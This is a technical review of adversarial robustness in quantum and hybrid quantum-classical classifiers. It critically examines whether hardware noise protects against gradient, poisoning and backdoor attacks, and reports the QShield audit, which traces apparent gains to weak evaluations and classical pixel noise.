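A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on many different inputs. Such a perturbation would weaken the argument that attacking a whole dataset takes too long, because the attacker can spread the shots over many images, estimate their average gradient and reuse the result. If the average gradient of the 784-pixel classifier were a third as long as a typical gradient for one image, a comparable estimate would take nine times as many shots. That is less than six days of machine time, compared with 17 years for 10,000 separate attacks.

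Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, constructed universal perturbations in simulation by placing one extra layer of gates in front of a trained classifier and adjusting the layer until the classifier mislabeled many inputs. The attacked digits remained recognizable, but their fidelity with the originals was only about 78%. This attack requires changing the quantum state directly, which an attacker who can only edit pixels cannot do.

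They also looked for universal adversarial examples, single inputs that fool several classifiers at once. For k classifiers and states of dimension D, they prove that such examples exist for at least a share R of inputs when the perturbation size ε satisfies

ε² ≥ (4/D) · ln[2k / (μ(1 − R))],

where μ is the lowest error rate among the classifiers without an attack. With D = 256, μ = 1% and R = 50%, the required size is 0.31 for one classifier and 0.36 for eight. The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over all possible quantum operations, which real images are not. In simulations, however, they found digits that fooled all eight of their classifiers with a fidelity of about 96%. For states of a quantum magnet, 37% of the test samples could fool all three classifiers in a group at a perturbation strength of 0.18. The attack still worked, though less often, when the attacker knew only one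 of the three.

Universal adversarial examples, which fool several classifiers at once, suggest a way to deal with drift in hardware noise. A machine on different days acts like a set of slightly different classifiers, so the attacker can simulate several plausible noise settings and look for an input that fools the classifier under all of them. This applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to calibrations instead of shots. The attacker may need a somewhat larger perturbation, and if the classifier is robust at the original input under even one of the settings, no perturbation within the limit will work for all of them.

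Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, argue that some circuits resist universal attacks. Their attacker can edit only the classical data, and their circuits spread the effect of any local change through all the qubits in a complicated way. In such chaotic circuits, no single edit should be able to produce the precise change that flips every label. The claim applies to angle encoding and rests partly on a conjecture supported by numerical evidence. It is consistent with the results of Gong and Deng, whose attacker can apply quantum gates to the state.

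Chaotic circuits are also hard to simulate with some standard methods, so they fit the case that Li and colleagues consider. But their complexity lies largely in Pauli strings that involve many qubits, which local depolarizing noise removes first. Device noise may therefore weaken this protection.

### Attacks and types of noise

The table shows how noise affects the attacker's search for an adversarial example. Shot noise in the classifier's final label affects all these attacks.

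| Attack | Shot noise | Depolarizing noise | Errors that move the boundary | Drift | Tests on quantum classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients from the machine | More shots overcome it | Takes about 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots | Follows the real boundary, except for errors in the shifts | Limits long attacks | Simulation and ibm_boston |
| Ideal classical simulation | No effect | No effect with balanced classes | Can miss the real boundary | Can miss the current boundary | Simulation |
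| Surrogate learned from outputs | One-time measurement | Larger one-time measurement | Learns most of them | Must measure again | Surrogates tested for accuracy, not attacks |
| Transfer from a classical network | No effect | No effect with balanced classes | Can miss the real boundary | Can miss the current boundary | Noiseless simulation, with mixed results |
| Gradient-free search | Many shots per comparison | Takes about 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots | Follows the real boundary | Can mimic an improvement | Noiseless simulation, as part of AutoAttack |
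| Universal perturbation | Many images share the shots | Many images share the extra shots | Follows the real boundary if measured on the machine | Can include several noise settings | Simulation |

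## Experiments that compare noisy and noise-free quantum classifiers

Researchers have tried only a few of these attacks on noisy quantum classifiers. Most published comparisons use FGSM or PGD and omit the most informative test, which is to craft adversarial examples on the noise-free circuit and run them on the noisy one. The results are still useful because they can be checked against a precise theoretical prediction. With exact probabilities and balanced classes, global depolarizing noise should not change the label assigned to any input, attacked or not, so any change in a simulation under these conditions must have another cause.

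### Iris flowers and 300 shots

Du and colleagues ran a small simulation to support their claim that noise protects quantum classifiers. They took 100 flowers from two iris species and used 60 for training and 40 for testing. Three measurements of each flower, padded with a zero and scaled to length 1, became the amplitudes of a two-qubit state. After 15 passes through the training data, a circuit with five trained layers labeled every test flower correctly. They added depolarizing noise only at test time, so the noise-free version (p = 0) had the same trained parameters as the noisy ones and is a proper control.

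In the 300-shot attack described earlier, the noisy versions kept some accuracy at perturbation limits where the control had none. Sampling errors in the labels alone can produce this pattern. The table gives the chance that 300 shots still return the correct label when an attack has lowered the noise-free probability of the correct class to 45%.

| p | Noisy probability of the correct class | Chance of a correct label |
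|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 36% |

The attacked flower is the same in every row and always on the wrong side of the boundary. The same errors affect clean flowers. The test flower from the earlier examples, with a noise-free probability of 58.92%, would get the wrong label about 27% of the time at p = 0.8.

Du and colleagues also attacked that flower using exact probabilities, which removes the shot noise. At p = 0.5 and a limit of 0.2, the attack lowered the probability of the correct class to 49.42%. Their formula gives a corresponding noise-free probability of 48.84%, so the noise-free circuit also misclassifies the same attacked flower.

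With a limit of 0.02, the attack lowered the noisy probability from 54.46% to 52.96%. This drop of 1.5 percentage points is too large, because a change of Euclidean length 0.02 can lower the probability by at most 1.0 point at p = 0.5. A possible explanation is that the update rule can move every feature by the full limit, which makes the whole change up to twice as long as stated. The error affects all noise levels alike and doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the perturbations in this experiment were probably larger than the stated limits.

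They then repeated the test at p = 0.5 and a limit of 0.02 with finite numbers of shots. The attacked flower got the wrong label with 50 shots and the correct one with 500 and 5,000. With 50 shots, however, even the clean flower would get the wrong label about a quarter of the time, so the one wrong label is weak evidence that the attack worked.

The experiment could have separated gradient masking from robustness by also scoring the attacked flowers from all three noise levels with exact probabilities. This would have shown whether the noise had weakened the attack or only made the labels less reliable.

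### Exact probabilities and more classes

Winderl and colleagues removed shot noise by simulating amplitude-encoded classifiers with exact probabilities and gradients. They compared each classifier without noise and with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Besides the iris flowers, they used medical records on diabetes and breast cancer, handwritten digits in two, four and ten classes, and CIFAR2, a set of airplane and truck photographs. Most of the circuits had 40 trained layers, but the iris circuit had two and the CIFAR2 circuit had 80.

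On the iris and medical data, noise improved accuracy at larger perturbation limits, but mostly after accuracy had already fallen close to 50% or below. The team doubts that this gain is useful in practice. Noise brought no significant gain on two digit classes and none on four or ten. It also did not help circuits that had already been adversarially trained on the two digit classes.

The CIFAR2 results show what happens near 50%. The classifier received 576 numbers describing the edges in each photograph, and the attacker could change each number by up to 0.03. (This is not a limit on pixels, so the results are not comparable with ordinary CIFAR-10 benchmarks.)

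| Accuracy | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 82.5% | 79% | 49% | 49% |
| Under attack | 56% | 58% | 49% | 49% |

The test set had 200 images, so the gain at p = 0.1 amounts to four images, while without any attack the noise caused seven more errors. At p = 0.5 the attack had no effect, most likely because the classifier gave every image the same label, which no attack can change. That label is correct for one class, so accuracy stays at about 50% at any perturbation limit. Once the noise-free classifier's accuracy falls below that, the broken classifier looks more robust, which would explain where the gains on the small datasets appeared.

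According to the theory, clean accuracy should have stayed at 82.5% with exact probabilities and balanced global noise. The noise must therefore have acted differently, and the positions of the noise channels in the circuit matter. The paper does not give the positions used in the experiments, and its only diagram of a noisy circuit is an example.

Winderl and colleagues report that the average certified distance for the digits 1 and 9 fell from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5, although the certificate should grow with balanced noise. The certificate formula implies that the typical gap between the two class probabilities shrank from about 0.35 to 0.003, a factor of more than 100. One global channel would have shrunk it by a factor of 1.8. The paper defines p as the probability of a random X, Y or Z error on one qubit, and under this definition a signal spread over about five of the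 eight qubits would shrink by the observed factor. The channels therefore probably acted on several qubits before the end of the circuit, and local noise of this kind can move the decision boundary.

A constant added to the output may be a second cause. Each model has one more trainable parameter than it has rotation angles, and the extra one could be this constant. If so, noise would shrink the signal but not the constant, and the constant would determine every label. Subtracting or retraining it would then restore much of the lost accuracy, and the attack would work again.

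The attacks were fairly weak. Because gradients of noisy circuits take a long time to simulate, the team used one-step FGSM on the digits and PGD on the iris flowers. A stronger attack might have removed a gain on the digits, but the digits showed none worth explaining, so that negative result is more reliable than the small gains elsewhere. To explain those gains, someone would have to run the noise-free adversarial examples on the noisy circuits and report the accuracy for each class.

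### Noise models of three IBM devices

Depolarizing noise is simpler than the errors of a real machine. Maußner and Reers (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators*, used noise models that IBM's software builds from recorded properties of three of its processors (Guadalupe, Lima and Jakarta). The classifier had four qubits, 16 layers and 384 trainable parameters. It classified images of four mathematical symbols, reduced to 8 × 8 pixels and encoded as rotation angles. The attack was ten-step PGD with the settings from the PennyLane tutorial, including a limit of 0.1 per pixel. The paper gives no shot count.

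| Simulator | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 98% | 48% |
| Guadalupe | 96% | 40% |
| Lima | 92% | 26% |
| Jakarta | 96% | 12% |

The classifier was less robust on every simulated device than it was without noise. If noise had masked the gradient, accuracy under attack should have risen. Ajmal and colleagues also found that noise reduced robustness when they retrained a four-qubit classifier at several noise levels.

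The size of the effect is much less certain. The test set had only 50 images, so the gap between the noise-free simulator and Guadalupe is a difference of four images and could easily be chance. The choice of test images alone cannot easily explain the larger gaps for Lima (22 percentage points) and Jakarta (36 percentage points).

However, the results for Guadalupe vary for reasons other than the choice of test images. In the main comparison, the undefended Guadalupe classifier kept 40% accuracy under PGD, but in the rows and error analysis for a stronger defense, it kept only 14%. Clean accuracy was 96% in both cases, on the same simulated device, and Maußner and Reers do not explain the difference. If it comes from separate training runs, accuracy can vary by 26 points between runs, which is more than the gap between the noise-free simulator and Lima. Their confidence intervals account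 only for the sampling of test images, so they cannot rule this out.

The noise-free classifier also seems to have been trained separately, so the comparison mixes the effect of noise on a trained circuit with its effect on training. Repeating the attack on each trained circuit with the noise switched off would separate the two effects. Several training runs per device would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

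Adversarial training had a much larger effect than any noise model. When adversarial images made up half of the training data, accuracy under PGD rose to 84% on Guadalupe and 92% without noise. Maußner and Reers conclude that device noise makes this kind of retraining less effective, but with 50 images, the eight-point gap is again too small to establish that.

### Noise and poisoned training data

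An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. This attack doesn't follow an input gradient, so a noisy gradient cannot stop it. The first version of *Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless concluded from its poisoning results that noise can act as a natural defense mechanism on today's quantum computers. A later version calls noise an "unreliable and asymmetric passive defense."

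The original claim came from work on QUID, an attack that changes the labels of training examples according to how similar their encoded quantum states are. Nowmi and colleagues tested the attack on a four-qubit hybrid classifier, with and without depolarizing noise and amplitude damping of 5% after every gate. The table gives the attack's success rate on handwritten digits without any other defense.

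| Share of training data poisoned | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1% | 57.1% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 60.4% |

The first version emphasizes the last two rows, where noise cut the success rate by about 40 percentage points, but noise raised it by even more in the first two rows. With noise, the success rate hardly depends on how much data the attacker poisoned, so most of the "successes" are probably ordinary mistakes by a noise-damaged classifier. On a set of 23 classes of Android malware, the rate with noise was similarly flat, at 82% to 83% for every level of poisoning. The noisy models differed from the control in their training algorithm as well as in noise.

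The later version keeps the finding that noise weakens QUID, at least with amplitude encoding, but adds two backdoor attacks. A backdoor makes the classifier return a label the attacker chose whenever the input or the circuit contains a hidden trigger. The first attack plants the trigger through poisoned training data. Nowmi and colleagues trained these classifiers without noise and then tested them with 1% depolarizing noise on the gates.

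For a two-layer amplitude-encoded digit classifier with 30% poisoned data, the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time without noise and 100% with it. With 10% poisoned data, noise reduced the success rate from 97% to 28%. But for a two-layer angle-encoded classifier, also with 10% poisoned data, noise raised the rate from 10% to 91%. At 50 layers, noise disabled the backdoor in the amplitude-encoded classifier, but the classifier was no longer better than guessing.

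The second backdoor attack inserts extra gates into the circuit. Even without noise, it rarely succeeded much more often than chance, so its low success rate under noise is not evidence that noise protects the classifier. The versions therefore differed mainly in which attacks the team tested. A result for one attack had seemed to be a general property of noise until the team tried others.

Without any attack, the same 1% noise severely reduced accuracy on the full digit set. A ten-layer angle-encoded classifier dropped from 83.6% to 23.6%, and a 50-layer amplitude-encoded one from 92.6% to 9.7%, roughly chance level for ten classes. Part of the loss may be repairable, because the classical layer that turns measurements into scores was trained on noise-free outputs and does not correct for how noise shrinks them.

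Nowmi and colleagues also ran FGSM and PGD, but only without noise. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01, a classical network kept 98% of its accuracy on the digits, compared with 48% for a two-layer angle-encoded classifier and 27% for a two-layer amplitude-encoded one. The paper's first version attributes the lack of noisy runs to the simulator, which could not compute gradients with noise switched on, while the later version attributes it to computing time. Neither problem prevents the simpler test of crafting adversarial images without noise and classifying them with noise. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether noise masks gradients or makes a classifier harder to fool at test time.

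### A 20-qubit processor

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim from hardware. They report that the quantum classifier in their 20-qubit experiment was more than 64 times as robust as a classical network, and they attribute this to the processor's noise. The classifier for the letters Q and T had 40 layers of gates and 181 trainable parameters. It added each of 169 pixel values to a trained angle and read the label from one qubit. Its accuracy on clean test data was 96%.

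They measured the gradients on the processor itself with the parameter-shift rule. To save time, they averaged the size of each pixel's gradient over 20 images and kept the top 15% of pixels, which accounted for about 90% of the total gradient size. The attack, called Mask-FGSM, changes only these pixels. In a 12-qubit simulation, attacking the top 25% of pixels worked about as well as attacking all of them. The mask also leaves out pixels whose gradients are mostly measurement noise, so it suits a noisy machine. The main text doesn't give a shot count.

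The claimed 64-fold advantage is in a score based on the logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability, and not in accuracy under attack. The sensitivity S is the change in the logit divided by the normalized strength of the perturbation, and the score is the average of 1/(1 + e^S) over 200 test samples. The score is 0.5 when an attack has no effect and near 0 when it is very effective.

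This score improves with noise even when the noise gives no protection. In the one-qubit classifier from the first section, a change from 0.70 to 0.80 flips the label at every level of depolarizing noise below p = 1. Computed with the slope at 0.70 and a data range of 1, the score behaves as follows.

| p | Sensitivity | Score | Does x = 0.80 fool the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Yes |
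| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Yes |

The score rises about 24-fold, but the decision boundary does not move. Zhang and colleagues derive the same effect in general form. They model the processor's noise as depolarizing, prove that it always lowers the sensitivity, and call the result a "natural gradient mask." Under their explanation, the adversarial examples still exist.

The score also exaggerates differences in sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output reacts. The quantum classifier scored 0.0089, a 64-fold advantage, so the classical network must have scored below about 0.00014. If all images behaved alike, these scores would correspond to sensitivities of about 4.7 and 8.9, which differ by less than a factor of two.

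To test whether noise was the cause, the team simulated noise-free quantum classifiers with three qubits and compared them with classical networks of similar size.

| Classifier | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum, 20-qubit processor | Clean | 0.0089 |
| Quantum, 20-qubit processor | Adversarial | 0.33 |
| Classical, compared with the processor | Clean | Below 0.00014 |
| Quantum, noise-free simulation | Apparently clean | 0.040 to 0.105 |
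| Classical, compared with the simulation | Apparently clean | 0.062 to 0.103 |

Neither kind of model was consistently ahead in the noise-free comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise-free scores are far below the 0.33 measured on the processor, and they take this as compelling evidence that noise made the difference. But 0.33 is the processor's score after adversarial training. The like-for-like comparison is with its score before that training, 0.0089, which is 4 to 12 times lower than the noise-free scores and so counts against their explanation.

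Even this reversed result deserves little weight, because the control used a different circuit. The score also varied widely between two classical networks of the same design, with 81 inputs, two hidden neurons and 167 parameters. The network in the second comparison scored 0.075, more than 500 times as high as the one compared with the processor. Some difference in training or in the attack must therefore have changed the score by much more than the 64-fold change that the team attributes to noise.

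A noise-free simulation of the same circuit, with the same trained parameters, would have been a better control. An ordinary computer could have run it, because the state of 20 qubits has about a million amplitudes, which take up some 17 megabytes of memory. Attacking both versions with the same images would have shown how much robust accuracy, if any, came from the processor's errors.

Adversarial training is the more promising part of the experiment. It raised the score from 0.0089 to 0.33 on the letters and from 0.105 to 0.339 on the cluster states. The processor was the same before and after, so its noise alone cannot explain the rise. Clean accuracy on the letters fell from 96% to 88%, and accuracy on adversarial images was 87%. The team made 200 adversarial samples per task before the retraining and attributes the gain to gradients turning away from those perturbations. If the test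 reused the old perturbations, an attack based on the new gradients could be more successful.

Each hardware experiment covers a different part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran both the attack and the classifier on a processor, but had no matching noise-free circuit for comparison. The ibm_boston experiment included such a circuit, but used labels calculated without noise.

### The comparisons side by side

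The attacks in the third column are the strongest that each team ran with noise present.

| Study | Noise-free control | Strongest attack with noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Same trained circuit | 50-step iterated FGSM, 300 shots | Some accuracy survives at larger limits, as sampling errors alone could cause |
| Winderl and colleagues | Apparently the same trained circuits | PGD on iris, FGSM on digits, exact gradients | Gains mostly near or below 50% accuracy, and none with four or ten digit classes |
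| Maußner and Reers | Same design, apparently trained separately | Ten-step PGD | 48% without noise; 40% (elsewhere 14%), 26% and 12% with it |
| Nowmi and colleagues | Same design, but a different training algorithm for QUID | Poisoning and backdoors, with no test-time gradient attack | Noise weakens some attacks and strengthens others |
| Zhang and colleagues | A different circuit with three qubits | Mask-FGSM with gradients from the processor | Higher score than one classical network, but lower than the noise-free control |

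## An adaptive audit of two hybrid quantum-classical models

Most of the comparisons so far lacked a matched control, a strong adaptive attack or both. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) includes both for two hybrid models, which combine a large classical network with a small simulated quantum circuit.

QShield was originally the name of one of these models, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Circuits Bolster Artificial Intelligence Against Malicious Attacks* presented as a new way to protect neural networks. In the current version of the paper, from December 2026, QShield is a method for auditing hybrid models. The original model is now called QShield-Net and is the first one the team audits.

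### Three explanations for a gain

A hybrid model may resist attacks better than a classical network for several reasons, and more than one can apply. Each leads to a prediction that an evaluator can test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Quantum processing | Changing the circuit changes the robustness, and a classical replacement for the circuit does worse |
| A weak evaluation | The gain disappears when the attacks are adapted to the model |
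| A classical side effect | A classical network with the same non-quantum ingredient is equally robust |

Azimi and colleagues begin with a mathematical analysis of the circuit, which tells them which attacks and controls they need.

### A ResNet with a small circuit attached

QShield-Net is built on ResNet-18, a standard image network. The team trained versions of it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and OrganAMNIST, a set of abdominal CT images showing 11 organs. The model classifies an image in six steps:

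1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1).
2. ResNet-18 computes a score for each class.
3. The model standardizes these scores, applies a random rotation to the list of scores, and uses the resulting numbers as rotation angles for four qubits.
4. CNOT gates, each of which flips one qubit if another is 1, entangle the qubits. Weak simulated device noise then acts on each qubit.
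5. The four qubits have 16 possible measurement results. The model reads the first 10 or 11 as classes and uses their probabilities as a second opinion.
6. A small classical network decides how much weight this opinion gets relative to ResNet-18's own.

The pixel noise and the random rotation are resampled on every pass, during both training and inference. The circuit has no trained parameters. The team built four versions, one without CNOT gates and three with different arrangements of them.

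The circuit's probabilities are computed exactly, so there is no shot noise. The device noise is very weak. Each qubit has a 0.2% chance of a random X, Y or Z error, a 0.15% chance of decaying from 1 to 0, and some dephasing.

### Entangled circuits with classical statistics

The paper's main theorem shows that a circuit can create a lot of entanglement and still produce only what a classical program with random numbers could.

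The diagonal of a density matrix contains the probabilities of the possible bit strings, and the other entries describe superposition. A measurement in the standard basis depends only on the diagonal. A CNOT gate permutes the bit strings, so it only rearranges the diagonal. Bit flips and amplitude damping move probability from one bit string to another at fixed rates. CZ gates, which only change signs, and dephasing don't affect the diagonal. The paper calls all these operations coherence-blind, meaning that the new diagonal depends only on the old one.

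If the data enter through separate rotations of each qubit and only coherence-blind operations follow, the encoded qubits behave like independent biased coins when measured, and the rest of the circuit acts as a fixed set of rules for changing the results. For example, if two qubits give 1 with probabilities of 20% and 30%, and a CNOT then flips the second when the first is 1, the results 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 56%, 24%, 6% and 14%. Flipping two coins with the same biases and applying the same rule gives the same probabilities, even though the qubits may be entangled.

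A single gate that creates superpositions after the encoding is enough to put a model outside this family. The states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 each behave like a fair coin when measured, but after a Hadamard gate, the first always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. No rule applied to coin flips could distinguish the two states. The one-qubit classifier from the first section is also outside the family when θ = −0.1, because its trained rotation turns a 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1.

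The theorem gives an attacker an exact classical surrogate. Unlike the simulation methods for noisy circuits described earlier, it requires neither strong noise nor averaging over random circuits. With the formula, computing one input gradient for QShield-Net takes only 1.4 to 2.0 times as long as for the plain ResNet-18. With the original circuit simulation, most attacks took 18 to 250 times as long per image as on the plain network, but only because the software was slow.

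The formula also shows that the arrangement of CNOT gates only relabels the measurement results. Device noise changes the circuit's output distribution by at most about 0.011 in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any set of results). Quantum processing therefore can't explain a robustness gain in this model.

### How the circuit loses the image

A more basic problem is that the circuit receives no usable information about the image. Standardizing the ten class scores gives them a mean of zero and a fixed spread, so the vector they form always has length 3 and only its direction depends on the image. The random rotation then replaces that direction with a completely random one.

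The circuit therefore draws its output at random from the same distribution for every image, apart from a negligible correction. In the trained models, the average outputs for different classes differed by at most 0.007 in total variation distance.

This distribution strongly favors one class. The rotation angles are small, so the qubits usually stay at 0000, which corresponds to class 0. With a chain of CNOT gates, the circuit gives class 0 an average probability of 89%. Class 0 is the digit zero, the bladder or the airplane, depending on the dataset.

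The models learned to use this bias during training. In 10 of the 12 trained models, ResNet-18 alone recognized at most 26% of the class 0 images, while the complete models recognized 72% to 100%. The small weighting network had learned to recognize these images from the pattern of ResNet-18's scores and to let the circuit's constant vote determine the prediction. On MNIST, this accounts for most of the measured robustness gain. Without class 0, the gain falls from 2.7 to 0.8 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

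### When averaged gradients are correct

QShield-Net computes the circuit's output outside the software that tracks derivatives, so automatic differentiation treats this output as a constant. Azimi and colleagues prove that this does not hinder an attacker who averages over enough passes in this model, although it looks like a typical cause of gradient masking.

Let ν be the pixel noise, ξ the circuit's output and L the attacker's loss. If the distribution of ξ depends on neither the image nor the pixel noise, then

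∇ₓE[L(x + ν, ξ)] = E[∇ₓL(x + ν, ξ)],

under mild conditions on L. Each gradient on the right treats ξ as a constant, as the software does. EOT therefore converges to the correct gradient. As a check, the team averaged gradients over 200 passes and compared them with gradients from the exact formula. The median cosine between them was at least 0.998 in every model.

The result does not hold if the circuit's output depends on the image. With a fixed rotation instead of a random one, a small change to the image would also change ξ, and the software's gradient would omit that effect. The team used the exact formula for such versions. Someone attacking a hybrid model on a real quantum processor may have the same missing term in the gradient, because automatic differentiation stops at the processor. The parameter-shift rule can supply the missing derivative.

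### What adaptive attacks left of the gain

Azimi and colleagues first ran eight standard attacks, mostly with the default settings of public software libraries. Across the four versions and three datasets, QShield-Net had a lower attack success rate than the plain ResNet-18 in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions involved an attack that changes a single pixel, and that attack rarely fooled any of the models.

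They then ran 30 attacks on QShield-Net and 11 on the plain network, using 500 images per dataset. The plain network needed fewer because attacks on it don't have to be adapted to randomness or to the circuit. The worst case for each image is the result of the most successful attack. They measured the selected adversarial images again with 20 fresh passes so that lucky draws would not inflate the attacks' success.

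The table gives robust accuracy for the plain network first, then the average across the four QShield-Net versions. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The Square results come from the full test sets.

| Attack | MNIST, limit 32/255 | OrganAMNIST, limit 8/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 500 queries | 48% / 92% | 56% / 81% | 56% / 76% |
| APGD, 10 steps | 12% / 23% | 27% / 36% | 20% / 29% |
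| Worst case of all attacks | 3.0% / 5.7% | 24.4% / 28.0% | 15.8% / 23.0% |
| Gain in the worst case | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |

The Square attack exaggerated the gain most, because it relies on comparing scores, and randomness in the model makes those comparisons unreliable. Even with 5,000 queries, it fooled the random models on only 2% to 13% of the images they had classified correctly. With the randomness switched off, it fooled the same models on 41% to 72%.

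This affects a common test for gradient masking, which compares the Square attack with gradient attacks. On a randomized model, Square may do worse than gradient attacks because it is too weak to reveal masking, so the evaluator also has to run it on a version of the model without randomness.

For the gradient attacks, the number of steps mattered much more than averaging. On MNIST, the standard PGD attack took ten steps of 2/255, so it could not reach the limit of 32/255. With 100 steps, its success rate against QShield-Net rose from 33–45% to 74–85%. Averaging over ten passes then added only 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points across all datasets, and 30 passes made little further difference. By contrast, averaging removed 16 points of robust accuracy from the parametric noise injection defense discussed earlier.

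Adversarial images made on the deterministic versions lowered the worst case by another 3.5 to 9.9 points on MNIST and up to 7.2 on OrganAMNIST, but by less than one on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, APGD succeeded on 84% to 88% of the images with the cross-entropy loss, but on only 17% to 45% with a common loss based on the differences between class scores. Testing with only the second loss would have made QShield-Net look much more robust.

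A weak evaluation therefore explains most of the apparent advantage on MNIST but much less on CIFAR-10, where the gain under ten-step APGD was close to the final gain.

### The same pixel noise in a classical network

To find the source of the remaining gain, Azimi and colleagues retrained QShield-Net and a series of controls from scratch, changing one component at a time. They trained each of the main models five times, with random seeds and training data matched across models. This was necessary because robust accuracy varied between runs of the same model by a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points.

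The most important control is the plain ResNet-18 trained and used with the same Gaussian pixel noise. The table gives average worst-case robust accuracy under a reduced suite of attacks, with the same limits as before. The retrained QShield-Net models use a chain of CNOT gates.

| Model | MNIST | OrganAMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-18 with pixel noise | 4.0% | 29.5% | 16.6% |
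| QShield-Net | 6.1% | 30.8% | 17.2% |
| QShield-Net without pixel noise | 3.0% | 29.2% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | 93.2% | 68.6% | 59.0% |

On CIFAR-10, adding pixel noise to the classical network raised its robust accuracy by 4.6 points, and removing the noise from QShield-Net lowered its accuracy by almost as much. The two noisy models differed by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 2.9. This is strong evidence that the pixel noise caused the gain.

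The evidence is weaker on the other datasets. The two noisy models are statistically indistinguishable there too, but the pixel noise accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.3 points that QShield-Net gained on MNIST and 2.9 of the 4.2 it gained on OrganAMNIST. The standard deviation of the noise is also only 0.08 times the per-pixel perturbation limit on MNIST and 0.32 times on OrganAMNIST, compared with 1.28 times on CIFAR-10.

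Gaussian noise was already known to make classical networks more robust. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links adversarial robustness to accuracy on noisy images, and reports that several defenses known to work only through vanishing gradients did not improve that accuracy. The noise in QShield-Net is too weak for a useful certificate, because randomized smoothing with it could guarantee a Euclidean radius of less than 0.04, while the attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.43.

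None of the circuit's features had a reproducible effect. The team replaced the circuit's random output with a constant or with equal probabilities for every class, fixed the weight of its vote, changed the CNOT gates, and removed or strengthened the device noise. Three of the 24 resulting comparisons had intervals that excluded zero, while chance alone would produce about one. None of the three effects appeared on a second dataset.

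Making the device noise 20 times stronger raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.4. But removing the noise also seemed to raise it, by 1.4 points, so there is no consistent trend. This circuit is also a poor test of whether device noise protects a classifier, because its output doesn't depend on the image. Stronger noise can only change the fixed distribution from which the output is drawn.

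Azimi and colleagues estimate that they could still have missed a contribution from the circuit of less than about 3 points on CIFAR-10 or 4 to 6 points on the other datasets. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference lies within a chosen margin, would be more informative. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one to a hybrid model that ranks stocks. Training the circuit instead of leaving it at its random starting values changed the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by less than 0.03.

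Adversarial training was far more effective than anything in QShield-Net. It put the classical network 38 to 87 points ahead of QShield-Net, with similar clean accuracy. Applying it to QShield-Net instead of the plain network changed robust accuracy by at most 2.9 points. At the larger limits that researchers normally use for MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the models without adversarial training had almost no robust accuracy left. (The adversarially trained models had only one training run each, but these differences are much larger than the variation between runs.)

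### A circuit that training ignored

The team's second model avoids the two problems of QShield-Net. It starts with a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Learned weights convert the network's internal features into 12 angles for a six-qubit re-uploading circuit, which encodes data in more than one layer, with other gates in between. Each of the circuit's two layers encodes six angles, entangles the qubits and applies trained rotations.

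These rotations create superpositions after the encoding, so the theorem about classical statistics doesn't apply. The learned weights stay fixed after training, so the circuit also receives information about the image. The model multiplies the circuit's output by a trained factor that starts at zero, then adds the result to ResNet-18's class scores.

Azimi and colleagues compared the circuit with two classical additions of the same kind, one built from sines and cosines and the other a small neural network. The table gives averages over three training runs. The parameter counts exclude the weights that connect each addition to ResNet-18.

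| Addition to ResNet-18 | Trained parameters | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with the addition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.9% | – |
| Quantum circuit | 24 | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Sines and cosines | 588 | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| Small neural network | 812 | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The differences are within the statistical error. The team had decided in advance to run a larger study if the quantum circuit and the sines and cosines differed by at least one point or if the interval excluded zero. The difference was 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.5, so they did not run the larger study.

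To test for gradient masking, they ran three strong gradient attacks, the Square attack with 5,000 queries, and adversarial images transferred from the same network with the circuit removed. The Square attack and the transferred images never fooled the model on an image where the gradient attacks had failed. On its own, the Square attack left robust accuracy about 6 to 8 points higher than the worst case. The comparison is fair because this model has no randomness and its gradients pass through the circuit. These results are good evidence that the complete model doesn't mask its gradients.

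The audit reveals little about the circuit, however, because the trained model hardly uses it. The circuit's average effect on the class scores peaked early in training at 0.002 to 0.036, then fell back to almost zero. The model therefore behaves like an ordinary adversarially trained network. A circuit that substantially influenced the label might still mask gradients.

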